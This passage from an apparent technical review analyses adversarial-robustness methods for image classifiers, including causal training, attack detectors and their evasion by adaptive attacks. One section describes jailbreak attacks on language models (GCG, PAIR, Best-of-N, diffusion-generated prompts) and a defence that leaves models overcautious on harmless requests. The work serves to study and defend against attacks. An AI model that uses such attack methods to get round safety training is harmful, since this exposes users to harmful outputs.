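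The published results, however, use a non-linear g, for which the formula does not hold. With Mądry training, the linear version reached 53.36% accuracy under PGD-20 and the non-linear version 54.44%. With TRADES, they reached 54.31% and 54.55%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of g matters little, but it accounts for over two fifths of the gain with Mądry training. They report no results for the method as derived, which would combine the linear classifier with the square roots.

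### What the style term gains

CausalAdv-M adds the style term to Mądry training, and CausalAdv-T adds it to TRADES. The following scores are percentages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy, and the last is the one from the end of training.

| Method | Clean, best | PGD-20, best | C&W-20, best | Clean, last | PGD-20, last | C&W-20, last |
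|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 83.56 | 51.92 | 51.00 | 84.65 | 46.38 | 46.73 |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42 | 54.44 | 52.51 | 83.72 | 51.82 | 50.93 |
| TRADES | 81.39 | 53.64 | 51.39 | 82.91 | 52.80 | 51.27 |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22 | 54.55 | 52.95 | 81.62 | 53.64 | 52.70 |

At the best checkpoint, the gain over Mądry training was 2.52 points under PGD-20, with a loss of 3.14 points in clean accuracy. The gain over TRADES was 0.91 points, with a clean-accuracy loss of 0.17. The gains over Mądry training and TRADES were 2.47 and 0.66 points on CIFAR-100, and 0.62 and 0.17 points on MNIST.

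Part of the first gain could come from the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES makes a similar trade without a style term, and CausalAdv-M scores one point lower than TRADES on clean images and 0.8 points higher under PGD-20. With λ lowered to 0.2, however, CausalAdv-T beat TRADES by 0.33 points on clean images and 0.42 under attack. These gains are small, but a trade-off cannot explain an improvement in both accuracies.

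The weight λ matters more than the paper's description of the methods as "relatively insensitive" suggests. As λ rose from 0.2 to 2.0, the clean accuracy of CausalAdv-T fell from 81.72% to 74.42%, and its PGD-20 score ended at 52.07%, below plain TRADES. CausalAdv-M achieved its headline score of 54.44% at λ = 1.0, but scored only 53.65% at 0.5 and 53.24% at 1.5, so the headline score may partly reflect the choice of λ.

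Baselines also differ between papers by more than CausalAdv-T's gain over TRADES. The TRADES paper reported 50.6% under PGD-20 for a ResNet-18, three points below Zhang and colleagues' figure. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) gives 51.65% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 at its best checkpoint. The paper's own modification, which does not involve style, raised this to 52.90%, a slightly larger improvement than CausalAdv-T's.

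### Stronger attacks

Gains under PGD-20 need confirmation because a defence can make the attack's search harder without making the network more robust. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and used it to test 49 defended models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13.

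Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a larger network, WRN-34-10, trained on CIFAR-10. CausalAdv-M scored 51.56%, compared with 49.58% for Mądry training, and CausalAdv-T scored 54.09%, compared with 52.46% for TRADES. These gains of 1.98 and 1.63 points are larger than those under PGD-20 (1.52 and 0.67), so they are unlikely to come from PGD failing to find adversarial examples. They are the best evidence that the style term improves robustness. CausalAdv-T's advantage shrinks to about one point when compared with the TRADES entry on RobustBench, which scored 53.08%.

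The evidence for the ResNet-18 is weaker. At the last checkpoint, CausalAdv-M's accuracy fell from 51.82% under PGD-20 to 48.05% under PGD-100. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign of genuine robustness, reasoning that a stronger attack should do more damage. They also point out that FGSM did less damage than PGD-20, and that black-box versions of PGD-20 left accuracy at 83.65%. But a fall of 3.77 points is unusually large. The last TRADES checkpoint in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples* lost only 0.49 points between the same two attacks, though the attack settings may have differed.

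Twenty steps were evidently too few to find the worst perturbations here. The gain at the last checkpoint holds under the stronger attack, since 48.05% is still above Mądry training's 46.38% under the weaker one, but the gain at the best checkpoint might not. If that network also lost 3.77 points, it would score 50.67%, below Mądry training's 51.92% under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues report neither PGD-100 nor AutoAttack results for that checkpoint.

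An adaptive attack that ran PGD on the full training loss lowered accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%. But the network doesn't use the second classifier to make predictions, so there is little reason to expect that attacking it as well would help. Running more attack steps lowered accuracy far more than attacking the full loss did.

### Style, or any second task?

An ablation removes parts of a method to see which matter. The paper's ablation regroups its main results by the terms each method contains, and adds no new training runs. Its CIFAR-100 columns repeat the CIFAR-10 values, listing Mądry training at 51.92% under PGD-20 when the main results give 25.15%. The comparison shows that adding the second classifier helps, but it doesn't include a network whose second classifier takes all the features, or a random selection of them, as input. That would show whether the orthogonal "style"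 directions are important.

Another analysis sorts test images by how far the attack moves the predicted label probabilities. CausalAdv-M beat Mądry training mainly on the images with the largest shifts. That fits the aim of alignment, but a large shift does not show whether lighting, background or something else caused it.

Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Models*, looked at the style features directly. They re-implemented CausalAdv and DICE, another adversarially trained causal method, along with two causal methods that do not use adversarial training, CAMA and CaaM. For each they measured two properties of the style signal. Distance correlation measures how strongly it depends on the image, from 0 for independence to 1. Pixel information measures how much a second network can reduce its error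 in reconstructing the image when it receives the signal in place of a constant. These are averages over MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

| Method | Separation of content and style | Distance correlation of style with image | Pixel information in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 0.917 | 0.711 | 0.368 |
| CaaM | 0.132 | 0.493 | 0.460 |
| CausalAdv | 0.819 | 0.128 | 0.006 |
| DICE | 0.424 | 0.587 | 0.275 |

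CausalAdv separates its two signals well, but its style signal contains almost nothing about the image. Even before the method adds noise, this signal reduces the reconstruction error by only about 0.6%. A signal that recorded lighting and background should reduce it much more. Earlier work on separating content from style treats an uninformative style signal as a failure, because random noise would also be independent of content. Ness and colleagues more cautiously leave open which properties a style signal should have. Their measurements at least give no support to the claim that these features encode style.

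They also report that methods with better separation were more robust, with a correlation of 0.82 across twelve combinations of four methods and three datasets. CaaM, which had the worst separation, was not adversarially trained and kept only 4.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so differences in training may account for much of the pattern.

The re-implementation by Ness and colleagues appears to be the only independent one of CausalAdv with published scores up to 2026. On CIFAR-10 it reached 80.5% clean accuracy, almost exactly the original figure, and averaged 45.4% accuracy over seven attacks. Four of those attacks used an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, which the network was not trained against, so the average is not comparable with the original scores. Ness and colleagues did not train Mądry or TRADES networks for comparison, so their results confirm that CausalAdv trains a robust network but do not test its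 advantage over these baselines.

If the style signal carries almost no information, the second classifier may help simply because it gives the shared features another task. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) added a second task unrelated to style or the label. They rotated each attacked image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained an extra classifier on the shared features to predict the angle. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-40-2, robust accuracy rose from 44.8% to 50.4% under both PGD-20 and PGD-100, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. Adding the rotation task to TRADES produced a gain of 1.22 points.

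These gains are about as large as CausalAdv's at the last checkpoint, which were 5.44 points over Mądry training and 0.84 over TRADES. The networks and schedules differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. The gains do show that an auxiliary loss can produce improvements of this size without a causal model.

Auxiliary tasks do not always improve robustness. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) found that a self-supervised loss helped at small perturbation budgets but could hurt at larger ones, and that it worked best when the training attack also targeted that loss. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that the attack did not need to target it. CausalAdv's gain therefore does not follow automatically from adding an auxiliary task, but no experiment has yet shown that the gain comes from style.

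### Robust overfitting

The difference between the best and last checkpoints comes from robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images. Tian and Mao report that on CIFAR-10, robust error can reach 44.19% on test images when it is near zero on training images. Ordinary training ends with a clean test error of about 4% when its training error is near zero.

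*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 worsens with the perturbation budget, from mild at 2/255 to severe at larger budgets up to 8/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting develops gradually in training with multi-step attacks, whereas catastrophic overfitting occurs in training with one-step attacks and abruptly reduces accuracy under multi-step attacks to nearly zero.

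Zhang and colleagues claim that CausalAdv greatly reduces robust overfitting. They compare a best score of 54.44% with a last score of 50.93%, but the first is a PGD-20 score and the second is the C&W score. The PGD-20 score at the last checkpoint is 51.82%, so the mistake makes their method look worse than it is. With the same attack at both checkpoints, robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell by the following numbers of points:

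| Network and data | Mądry | CausalAdv-M | TRADES | CausalAdv-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 2.62 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.42 | 3.41 | 4.65 | 2.21 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 1.11 | 0.06 |

The style term made the fall smaller in four of the six comparisons and larger in the other two. It seems to reduce overfitting in most cases, as many forms of regularization do.

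The derivation itself has nothing to say about overfitting, because it concerns whole distributions and not finite samples. When the training loss reaches zero, the network matches the adversarial conditional on every training image, yet it may fail on nearly half of the attacked test images. Tian and Mao asked whether the attacked distribution itself changes in a way that makes this worse. What they call the induced distribution is the adversarial distribution P_θ(X̃,Y) at a given moment of training. They tested it as follows:

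1. They ran adversarial training and saved the network at regular checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint they attacked every training and test image, using the saved network as the target.
3. They trained a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, without further attacks.
4. They measured its error on the attacked test images.

On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% at checkpoint 80 to 23.89% at checkpoint 120, as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On a ten-class selection from ImageNet, where overfitting began earlier, it rose from 21.65% at checkpoint 20 to 38.52% at checkpoint 60. On MNIST, robust overfitting did not occur, and the error stayed low throughout. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced both the robust generalization gap and the new network's error.

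The early error of 3.6% is surprising because it is slightly below the error of ordinary training on clean images. Label leaking may explain it, if the perturbations follow a pattern that reveals the label while the target network is still simple. Perturbing the test images without using their true labels would show whether it does. If so, part of the later increase in error comes from the loss of this clue rather than from harder images.

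Tian and Mao offer another explanation, based on what they call local dispersion. They start the attack from two random points near the same image and measure the average squared distance between the two results. Against a linear classifier, that distance would be small because every perturbation points the same way. The distance grew during adversarial training; the attacked images moved closer to their originals on average, but the directions of the perturbations spread out. Tian and Mao conjecture that the decision boundary becomes more complicated as the network memorizes attacked training images. A perturbed training image then gives less information about how the attack will change a similar test image.

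They prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss for a model fitted to such data. It contains the term

(2β/√m) · (√D + √d · ε)

where D is the average local dispersion, m is the number of training images, d is the number of values per image and β limits how fast the loss can change. As D grows, so does the bound. But two perturbed versions of one image can differ by at most 2ε in each value, so √D cannot exceed 2√d · ε. Dispersion can therefore at most triple this term, while the measured error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold. The bound gives the direction of the effect and leaves most of its size unexplained.

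Competing explanations include sharp minima of the loss, label noise and memorization. Tian and Mao point out that two of them conflict, since one holds that training examples with large losses are the cause and the other that those with small losses are. They add that the available remedies improve robust test error by only a few points. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still describes robust generalization as a persistent challenge, and lists explanations based on sample size, the expressive power of networks, and the stability and dynamics of training.

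*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the account closest to the causal one. It follows individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last and finds that some lose their robustness, although the network still classifies their clean versions correctly. The paper concludes that the network keeps the features that identify the class but also memorizes noise from the training images, which an attacker can use to override those features. This noise is spurious in the causal sense, but its link to the label arises by chance in the training sample, as with Nakkiran's black and white images.

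## Measuring and reducing the distance between clean and adversarial data

CausalAdv aims to reduce a distance between label probabilities that nobody can observe. The distance between the input marginals, P(X) and P_θ(X̃), is easier to estimate because it takes only a batch of clean images and a batch of attacked ones. Some defences use this distance to detect attacks, and others train a network to reduce it.

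### Maximum mean discrepancy

The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Take any function of an image, average it over clean images and over attacked images, and note the difference. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class can produce. A kernel k(x, z), which scores how similar two images are, defines the class and gives the maximum a simple form:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(X̃, X̃′)] − 2E[k(X, X̃)]

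X and X′ are independent clean images, and X̃ and X̃′ are independent attacked ones. The formula compares similarity within each set with similarity between the sets. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)), whose bandwidth σ determines how far apart two images can be and still count as similar. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the earlier example of night and day scenes, the clean brightness values are 0.40 and 0.60, and the small attack moves them to 0.41 and 0.59. With a bandwidth of σ = 0.1, the average similarity is 0.568 among clean scenes, 0.599 among attacked scenes and 0.580 between the two sets, so MMD² is only 0.007. With σ = 0.01, the same attack gives an MMD² of 0.39. The large attack, which swaps the brightness of the two classes, gives an MMD² of zero at every bandwidth because the MMD ignores labels.

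An MMD estimate from finite batches is almost never exactly zero, so researchers need a threshold. To set one with a permutation test, they pool the two batches, shuffle them into two new ones many times, and recompute the MMD each time. They conclude that the batches differ if the original MMD exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%. The test's power is the share of attacked batches it detects.

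### Whether a test can detect attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) applied a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to clean and attacked images and usually found no difference. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) reproduced this failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. The result is puzzling because, under a fixed labelling rule, a network would make errors equally often on both sets of images if they had the same distribution.

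Gao and colleagues blame the test, and name three factors that earlier work had missed:

1. The kernel was a Gaussian on raw pixels, which treats all parts of the image space alike and needs many images to find a difference confined to one part. They add a comparison of the features φ(x) from the second-to-last layer of a trained network.
2. Nobody had tuned the kernel. They choose its parameters to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises power.
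3. Attacked images may depend on one another, for instance when an attacker makes four versions of one photograph. A permutation test assumes independence and can otherwise raise too many false alarms. They replace it with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the estimate by correlated random numbers.

The resulting kernel is

k(x, z) = [(1 − β) · s(φ(x), φ(z)) + β] · q(x, z)

where s is a Gaussian kernel on features, q is a Gaussian kernel on pixels and β lies between 0 and 1.

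Dependence, the third factor, cannot explain the earlier failure because it makes a test find too many differences rather than too few. It also matters less to a defender, because false alarms occur on clean images, which are usually independent. The measured dependence was also small. For FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 training images, the dependence score was 2% above that of clean images at a budget of 8/255 and 13% above at 20/255.

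For the main experiments, Gao and colleagues tuned the kernel on 500 clean and 500 attacked images, tested it on 100 random subsets of the remaining images, and repeated this 20 times. Attack budgets ranged from 6/255 to 20/255. Their test had the highest power under all six attacks, and it worked well even when the features came from a different network than the one under attack. Its false-alarm rate was 5.3% on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. Two alternatives that used features from single-image detectors flagged clean batches far too often to be valid tests.

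They also tried attacks that lower the test statistic while raising the network's loss. These fooled the network on 61.34% of images, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected them. But the attacker could only target a fixed kernel, while the defender retuned the kernel on part of the suspicious data. That advantage depends on having hundreds of suspicious images.

The dispute about detection is therefore largely settled in favor of the view that clean and attacked images come from different distributions. This is consistent with CausalAdv's assumption of a shared support, because two distributions can cover the same inputs with very different frequencies. The test does not use labels, so it does not show that P(Y|X) changes.

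### Measuring spread instead of averages

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that Gao and colleagues' test loses power quickly as batches shrink. It detected 83.2% of batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 4/255, but only 29.2% of batches of 10. Zhou and colleagues argue that the MMD compares averages in the space the kernel defines, while attacks mainly change the spread and stability of features. The MMD does respond to spread in principle, but sampling noise can hide that response in a small batch.

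They propose two other statistics. Variance discrepancy compares the spread of features in each set, V = E[k(X, X)] − E[k(X, X′)], and squares the difference between the two values. In the brightness example with σ = 0.1, V is 0.43 for clean scenes and 0.40 for attacked ones, because the attack moves the two brightness values closer together. The second statistic measures stability:

1. Add random Gaussian noise to an image 200 times and extract the network's features each time.
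2. Compute the covariance matrix of these features, which records how strongly and in which directions they vary.
3. Apply the MMD to the covariance matrices of the clean and suspicious images, instead of to the images themselves.

USAD combines both statistics, accounting for the correlation between them on clean data, and sets its threshold with a permutation test. The table gives the percentage of attacked batches that each test detected under PGD at 4/255. MMD-DUAL is an MMD test that combines several kernels. The adaptive attack tries to fool the network and lower the USAD statistic at the same time.

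| Images in batch | Gao and colleagues | MMD-DUAL | USAD | USAD, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.2 | 75.2 | 100 | 81.8 |
| 20 | 48.6 | 97.8 | 100 | 99.8 |
| 30 | 65.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 83.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Variance discrepancy alone detected every batch from ordinary attacks. An attack aimed at it reduced its power to 18.6% with 10 images and 61.4% with 50. The stability statistic kept more power against attacks aimed at it, with 38.8% and 91.4%, which is the main argument for including it.

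The combination detects fewer attacks than variance discrepancy alone when attacked images are rare. When only 10 images in a batch of 50 were attacked, USAD detected 35.0% of the batches, variance discrepancy 77.8%, and Gao and colleagues' test 5.2%. Weak attacks are also harder to detect. At a budget of 2/255, USAD detected about 76% of fully attacked batches of 50.

Zhou and colleagues warn that such tests check whether two distributions are equal, not whether anyone has attacked the images. A new camera or a change of season could trigger an alarm if it altered the spread or stability of the features. They report that the values of the two statistics made it easy to tell a harmless shift from attacks in their experiments, but the test itself only accepts or rejects equality. The test also needs clean reference images that represent current use, and an alarm applies to a whole batch without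 identifying which images were attacked.

### A bound, a detector and a denoiser

*DDAD*, which appeared at a 2025 conference as *One Stone, Two Birds*, turns the distance into a defence. In it, Zhang and colleagues prove the bound given earlier, adversarial error ≤ clean error + d₁(P(X), P_θ(X̃)). It rests on their assumption that attacks never change the correct label. The network's chance of error at an input x, err(x), is then the same for clean and attacked images, so

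adversarial error − clean error = Σ_x (P_θ(x) − P(x)) · err(x) ≤ ½ · d₁(P(X), P_θ(X̃))

The sum is largest when the network is wrong on exactly the inputs that the attack made more common. It then equals the total variation distance, which is half of d₁, so the published bound is twice as loose as it needs to be.

The bound is more informative when we use the error rates to infer the distance. The standard network on RobustBench has a clean error of 5.22% and an adversarial error of 100%, so under this assumption the total variation distance must be at least about 0.95. An attack that succeeds this often must produce images that almost never occur in clean data.

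The paper infers that attackers can evade a detector only by bringing their images closer to the clean distribution, which limits the damage they can do. This would be true of a detector that measured d₁, but d₁ has no unbiased estimator, so DDAD uses the MMD, which can be tiny when d₁ is large. The small attack on the night and day scenes has the largest possible d₁ and reduces accuracy to zero, yet its MMD² is 0.007 at the wider bandwidth.

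DDAD's own results on ImageNet show the same gap. Robust accuracy was 53.75% with a detection threshold of 0.025 but fell to 0.46% at 0.030, presumably because the detector no longer flagged the attacked batches. Images with an MMD statistic below 0.030 could evidently still reduce the classifier's accuracy to almost zero.

The defence has three stages:

1. Tune the kernel, as Gao and colleagues did, so that the MMD separates clean from attacked images as well as possible.
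2. Add Gaussian noise to attacked images and train a denoising network on them. Its loss is the MMD between its outputs and clean images, plus 0.01 times the cross-entropy of a fixed, normally trained classifier on those outputs. The second term is necessary because the MMD would not notice if the denoiser turned cats into horses and horses into cats.
3. In use, compare each batch of 100 images with clean reference images. Batches below the threshold go straight to the classifier, and the others go through the denoiser first.

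The comparison includes adversarially trained networks and purification methods, which use a generative model to clean every image. The table shows the most robust method of each kind, with results in per cent. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.51 | 63.38 | 64.02 | 34.96 |
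| Purification | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.74 | 42.15 |
| DDAD | 94.16 | 67.53 | 78.61 | 53.85 |
| DDAD, denoiser only | 85.07 | 71.76 | – | – |

In the last row, adding the detector to the denoiser lowers robust accuracy by 4.2 points and raises clean accuracy by 9.1 points. This trade-off holds only if clean images arrive in batches with few attacked ones. When half of each CIFAR-10 batch was attacked, overall accuracy was 77.8%, about three points below the average of the separate clean and robust scores and 2.1 points above the best adversarially trained network in the comparison.

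The robust scores probably overstate how well the defence works. In the published pseudo-code, the adaptive attack moves images to *increase* the sum of the MMD and 0.01 times the cross-entropy. An attacker trying to avoid detection would lower the MMD, as in the tests of USAD, and give the cross-entropy more weight. Scores for denoising defences also vary widely with the attack. DDAD kept 87.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA+EOT, an older attack on such defences, but 67.53% under the attack used in the table. Even if the lower score is accurate, it is below the RobustBench record of 73.71%, which an adversarially trained network achieved on single images.

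### Aligning features or predictions

DDAD's denoiser aligns the images. A defence can instead leave the images unchanged and train the classifier to align its internal features, or its predictions, across clean and adversarial data.

Song, He and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, treat clean and attacked images as two domains. They wanted networks trained on one-step attacks, which take little compute, to withstand other attacks as well. Their loss reduces the differences between the means and covariances of the network's high-level representations of clean and attacked images. Matching these statistics could still align clean images of one class with attacked images of another, so a further term uses the labels to pull each image's representation towards the centre of its own class and away from the others.

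Adversarial training makes each attacked image from a known clean image, so it can align predictions pair by pair. If the predictions agree for every pair, their distributions over clean and attacked images also agree, but the reverse does not hold. Pairing therefore seems the safest form of alignment. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, adding to adversarial training a penalty on the squared difference between the logits of an image and its attacked version. Logits are the class scores that a network computes before it converts them to probabilities.

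A network trained with adversarial logit pairing had a reported accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet under a targeted PGD attack, in which the attacker aims for a particular wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) re-evaluated the network with more steps of PGD in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

A penalty on pairs of clean and attacked images covers only the attacked images that the training attack finds. If that attack stops early, the network's outputs can match on those pairs but still differ for other perturbations within the budget. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the training used targeted attacks, which do not search for the worst case that Mądry and colleagues' objective requires.

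The penalty can also fall without the network becoming more robust. Suppose a network with two classes gives logits of (4, 0) to a clean image and (1, 3) to its attacked version. The squared difference is 18. Dividing all logits by 10 reduces it to 0.18, although the attack still flips the prediction. The cross-entropy term discourages such small logits, but a low pairing loss does not guarantee that both images get the same prediction. Pairing can still work, since TRADES also penalizes differences within pairs and remains robust under AutoAttack.

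### Keeping the two distributions apart

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Their method, AdvProp, uses attacked images as extra training data to improve accuracy on ordinary images. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the two kinds of image have different distributions and a standard network applies the same normalisation to both.

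Batch normalisation subtracts a feature's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 on both clean and attacked images, but a mean of 0 on the clean ones and 2 on the attacked ones. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2, so after normalisation the clean images average −0.71 and the attacked ones +0.71. Later layers therefore receive two displaced clusters. AdvProp gives attacked images their own normalisation layers and shares all other weights. At test time, it normalises using only the layers for clean images.

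AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, by 0.7 points to 85.2%. It also raised accuracy by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and lowered the error score on artificially corrupted images by 6.5 points. These results are unusual because AdvProp trains on attacked images, which often lowers clean accuracy.

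AdvProp partly aligns clean and adversarial data. It normalises the two sets separately, so both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at every batch normalisation layer, before the learned rescaling. This removes the simplest differences between them without relying on the shared weights. However, it requires knowing which set an image belongs to, which is possible during training but not when an attacker submits an image. AdvProp therefore improves accuracy on ordinary and naturally difficult images, not robust accuracy. Using both sets of layers as a defence would require a detector like DDAD's.

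### Prompts that the training data miss

Researchers have also studied a different gap for language models, between the prompts in a training set and the prompts that people could write. A model may refuse a harmful request in the wording it saw during training, yet comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial training handles small changes to each training prompt well but covers too few prompts.

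The goal also differs from image classification. A perturbed image should keep its label, whereas here no prompt at all should produce a harmful response. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) therefore starts from the response and works backwards:

1. Take a harmful response y from a dataset.
2. Use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to generate 1,000 prompts x that might have led to y.
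3. Submit the prompts to the model under training, have an automated judge score the answers for harm, and keep the 16 most effective prompts. This gives 1,600 prompts in total.
4. Train on these prompts while an inner attack perturbs their embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents words.

With r for a refusal, θ₀ for the parameters before this training and δ for the change to the embeddings, the objective is

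min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_δ ( log Q_θ(y|x+δ) − log Q_θ(r|x+δ) ) ] + λ · E_x KL(Q_θ₀(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x))

The first part makes the harmful response less likely and the refusal more likely. The second part, averaged over ordinary conversations, keeps the model's behaviour on them close to the original. Only the number of steps limits the inner attack, which has no fixed budget.

Hu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and tested them on 100 harmful behaviours from a separate benchmark. The table gives the percentage of behaviours for which each attack succeeded on Llama3-8B. GCG searches for an effective string of characters, PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt, Best-of-N (BoN) tries many random variations, and Inpainting generates prompts with a diffusion model. The last column is the score on XSTest, which measures how often a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

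| Training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding attacks only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT (embedding and text attacks) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

The two components address different attacks, and only their combination substantially lowers the share of behaviours for which at least one attack succeeds. On Qwen2.5-14B, that share was 18% after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT.

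Almost all of DAT's advantage comes from the Inpainting attack, which uses the same method that generated DAT's training prompts. Against the other attacks on Llama3-8B, DAT does about as well as training on embedding attacks alone. The main evaluation doesn't include past-tense rewrites or translations, even though failures on such prompts motivated the method. The models also become overcautious, with XSTest scores falling by almost 20 points for Llama3-8B and 28 for Qwen2.5-14B, although Llama3-8B's general knowledge scores hardly change.

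Hu and colleagues justify the method with a bound similar to DDAD's. If the loss never exceeds M in size, and the diffusion model's prompts for a given response differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of at most ε, then

|real risk − risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε

The bound applies to prompts as the diffusion model generates them, but DAT keeps only 16 in 1,000. Selecting the top 1.6% of a distribution gives a new distribution whose total variation distance from the original is 0.98. So if the diffusion model imitates real prompts faithfully, the selected prompts are distributed very differently from real ones, and the bound is almost uninformative about training on them.

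In an ablation, the model resisted 78% of attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, and 39% after training on the 16 least effective. With a single effective prompt per behaviour, it resisted 46%. Using more prompts helped, as the bound would suggest, but which prompts DAT selected mattered more than how many it used. DAT's success therefore supports finding varied prompts that work against the model more than it supports matching the distribution of real prompts.

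## Confounders and instrumental variables

In the CausalAdv graph of Zhang and colleagues, style and label are independent, and only conditioning on the photograph connects them. A rival account assumes that a hidden confounder affects both the image and the label, which connects the two even without conditioning. A network trained on labelled images learns the confounder's effect along with the object's, and an attacker exploits the confounder's effect. Economists have long used instrumental variables to remove hidden confounding, and several defences try to do the same for images.

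### A common cause of image and label

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, introduce the account with the example of handwritten digits. Images of the digit 1 tend to contain many vertical edges, so a network can score well by counting edges without learning the digit's overall shape. An attacker can then fool the network by adding a few faint edges, which is much easier than redrawing the digit.

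Their graph has the arrows X ← U → Y and X → Y, where U is the hidden confounder. They define the confounding effect as the difference between P(Y|X=x), which a network learns from data, and P(Y|do(X=x)), which would hold if somebody set the image to x. They argue that a small perturbation does not change the object, so it cannot alter P(Y|do(X=x)), and any success of the attack must come from confounding.

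To illustrate this, they generated 10,000 training images of triangles, squares and circles, each with small coloured blocks. Each block had an 80% chance of being the colour typical of the image's class. PGD mainly recoloured the blocks when attacking an ordinary network, but altered the shapes when attacking a network trained with their defence. However, the perturbation budget was 128/255, sixteen times the usual one, and they had built the misleading pattern into the dataset. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how much of the vulnerability in real photographs comes from it.

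The confounding account fits the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues better than CausalAdv does, because a common cause would make style informative about the label.

Zhang and colleagues want a robust network to rely on the confounder in their graph, whereas Tang and colleagues want to remove the influence of theirs. In Zhang and colleagues' graph, the confounder is content, which causes both the image and the label, and no arrow runs from image to label. Changing an image's pixels would therefore leave the label probabilities unchanged, at one tenth for each CIFAR-10 class, so a classifier that followed only P(Y|do(X=x)) would give the same answer for every image. Tang and colleagues' aim makes sense only if the image causes the label.

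Confounding can exist only in the training data, where Y is the label. Tang and colleagues describe Y as the network's prediction, but a network computes its prediction from the pixels alone, so a confounder can affect the prediction only through the pixels.

### How an instrument works

If researchers could observe the confounder, they could compare cases that share the same value of it. An instrumental variable R allows them to estimate the effect of X on Y without observing U. It has to meet two conditions:

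- Independence: R is independent of the confounder.
- Exclusion: R affects Y only through X.

R must also change X, or there is nothing to compare. In a well-known example, the economist David Card studied the effect of schooling on earnings. Ability and family background affect both, so a simple comparison of earnings is misleading. Card used the distance to the nearest college as an instrument, since people who grow up near a college tend to stay in education longer. The exclusion condition would fail if, say, colleges were mostly in cities with higher wages.

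For a linear case, let U and R be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that both have variance 1. Let X = R + U and Y = X + 2U. The true effect of X on Y is 1, and there are four equally likely outcomes:

| R | U | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

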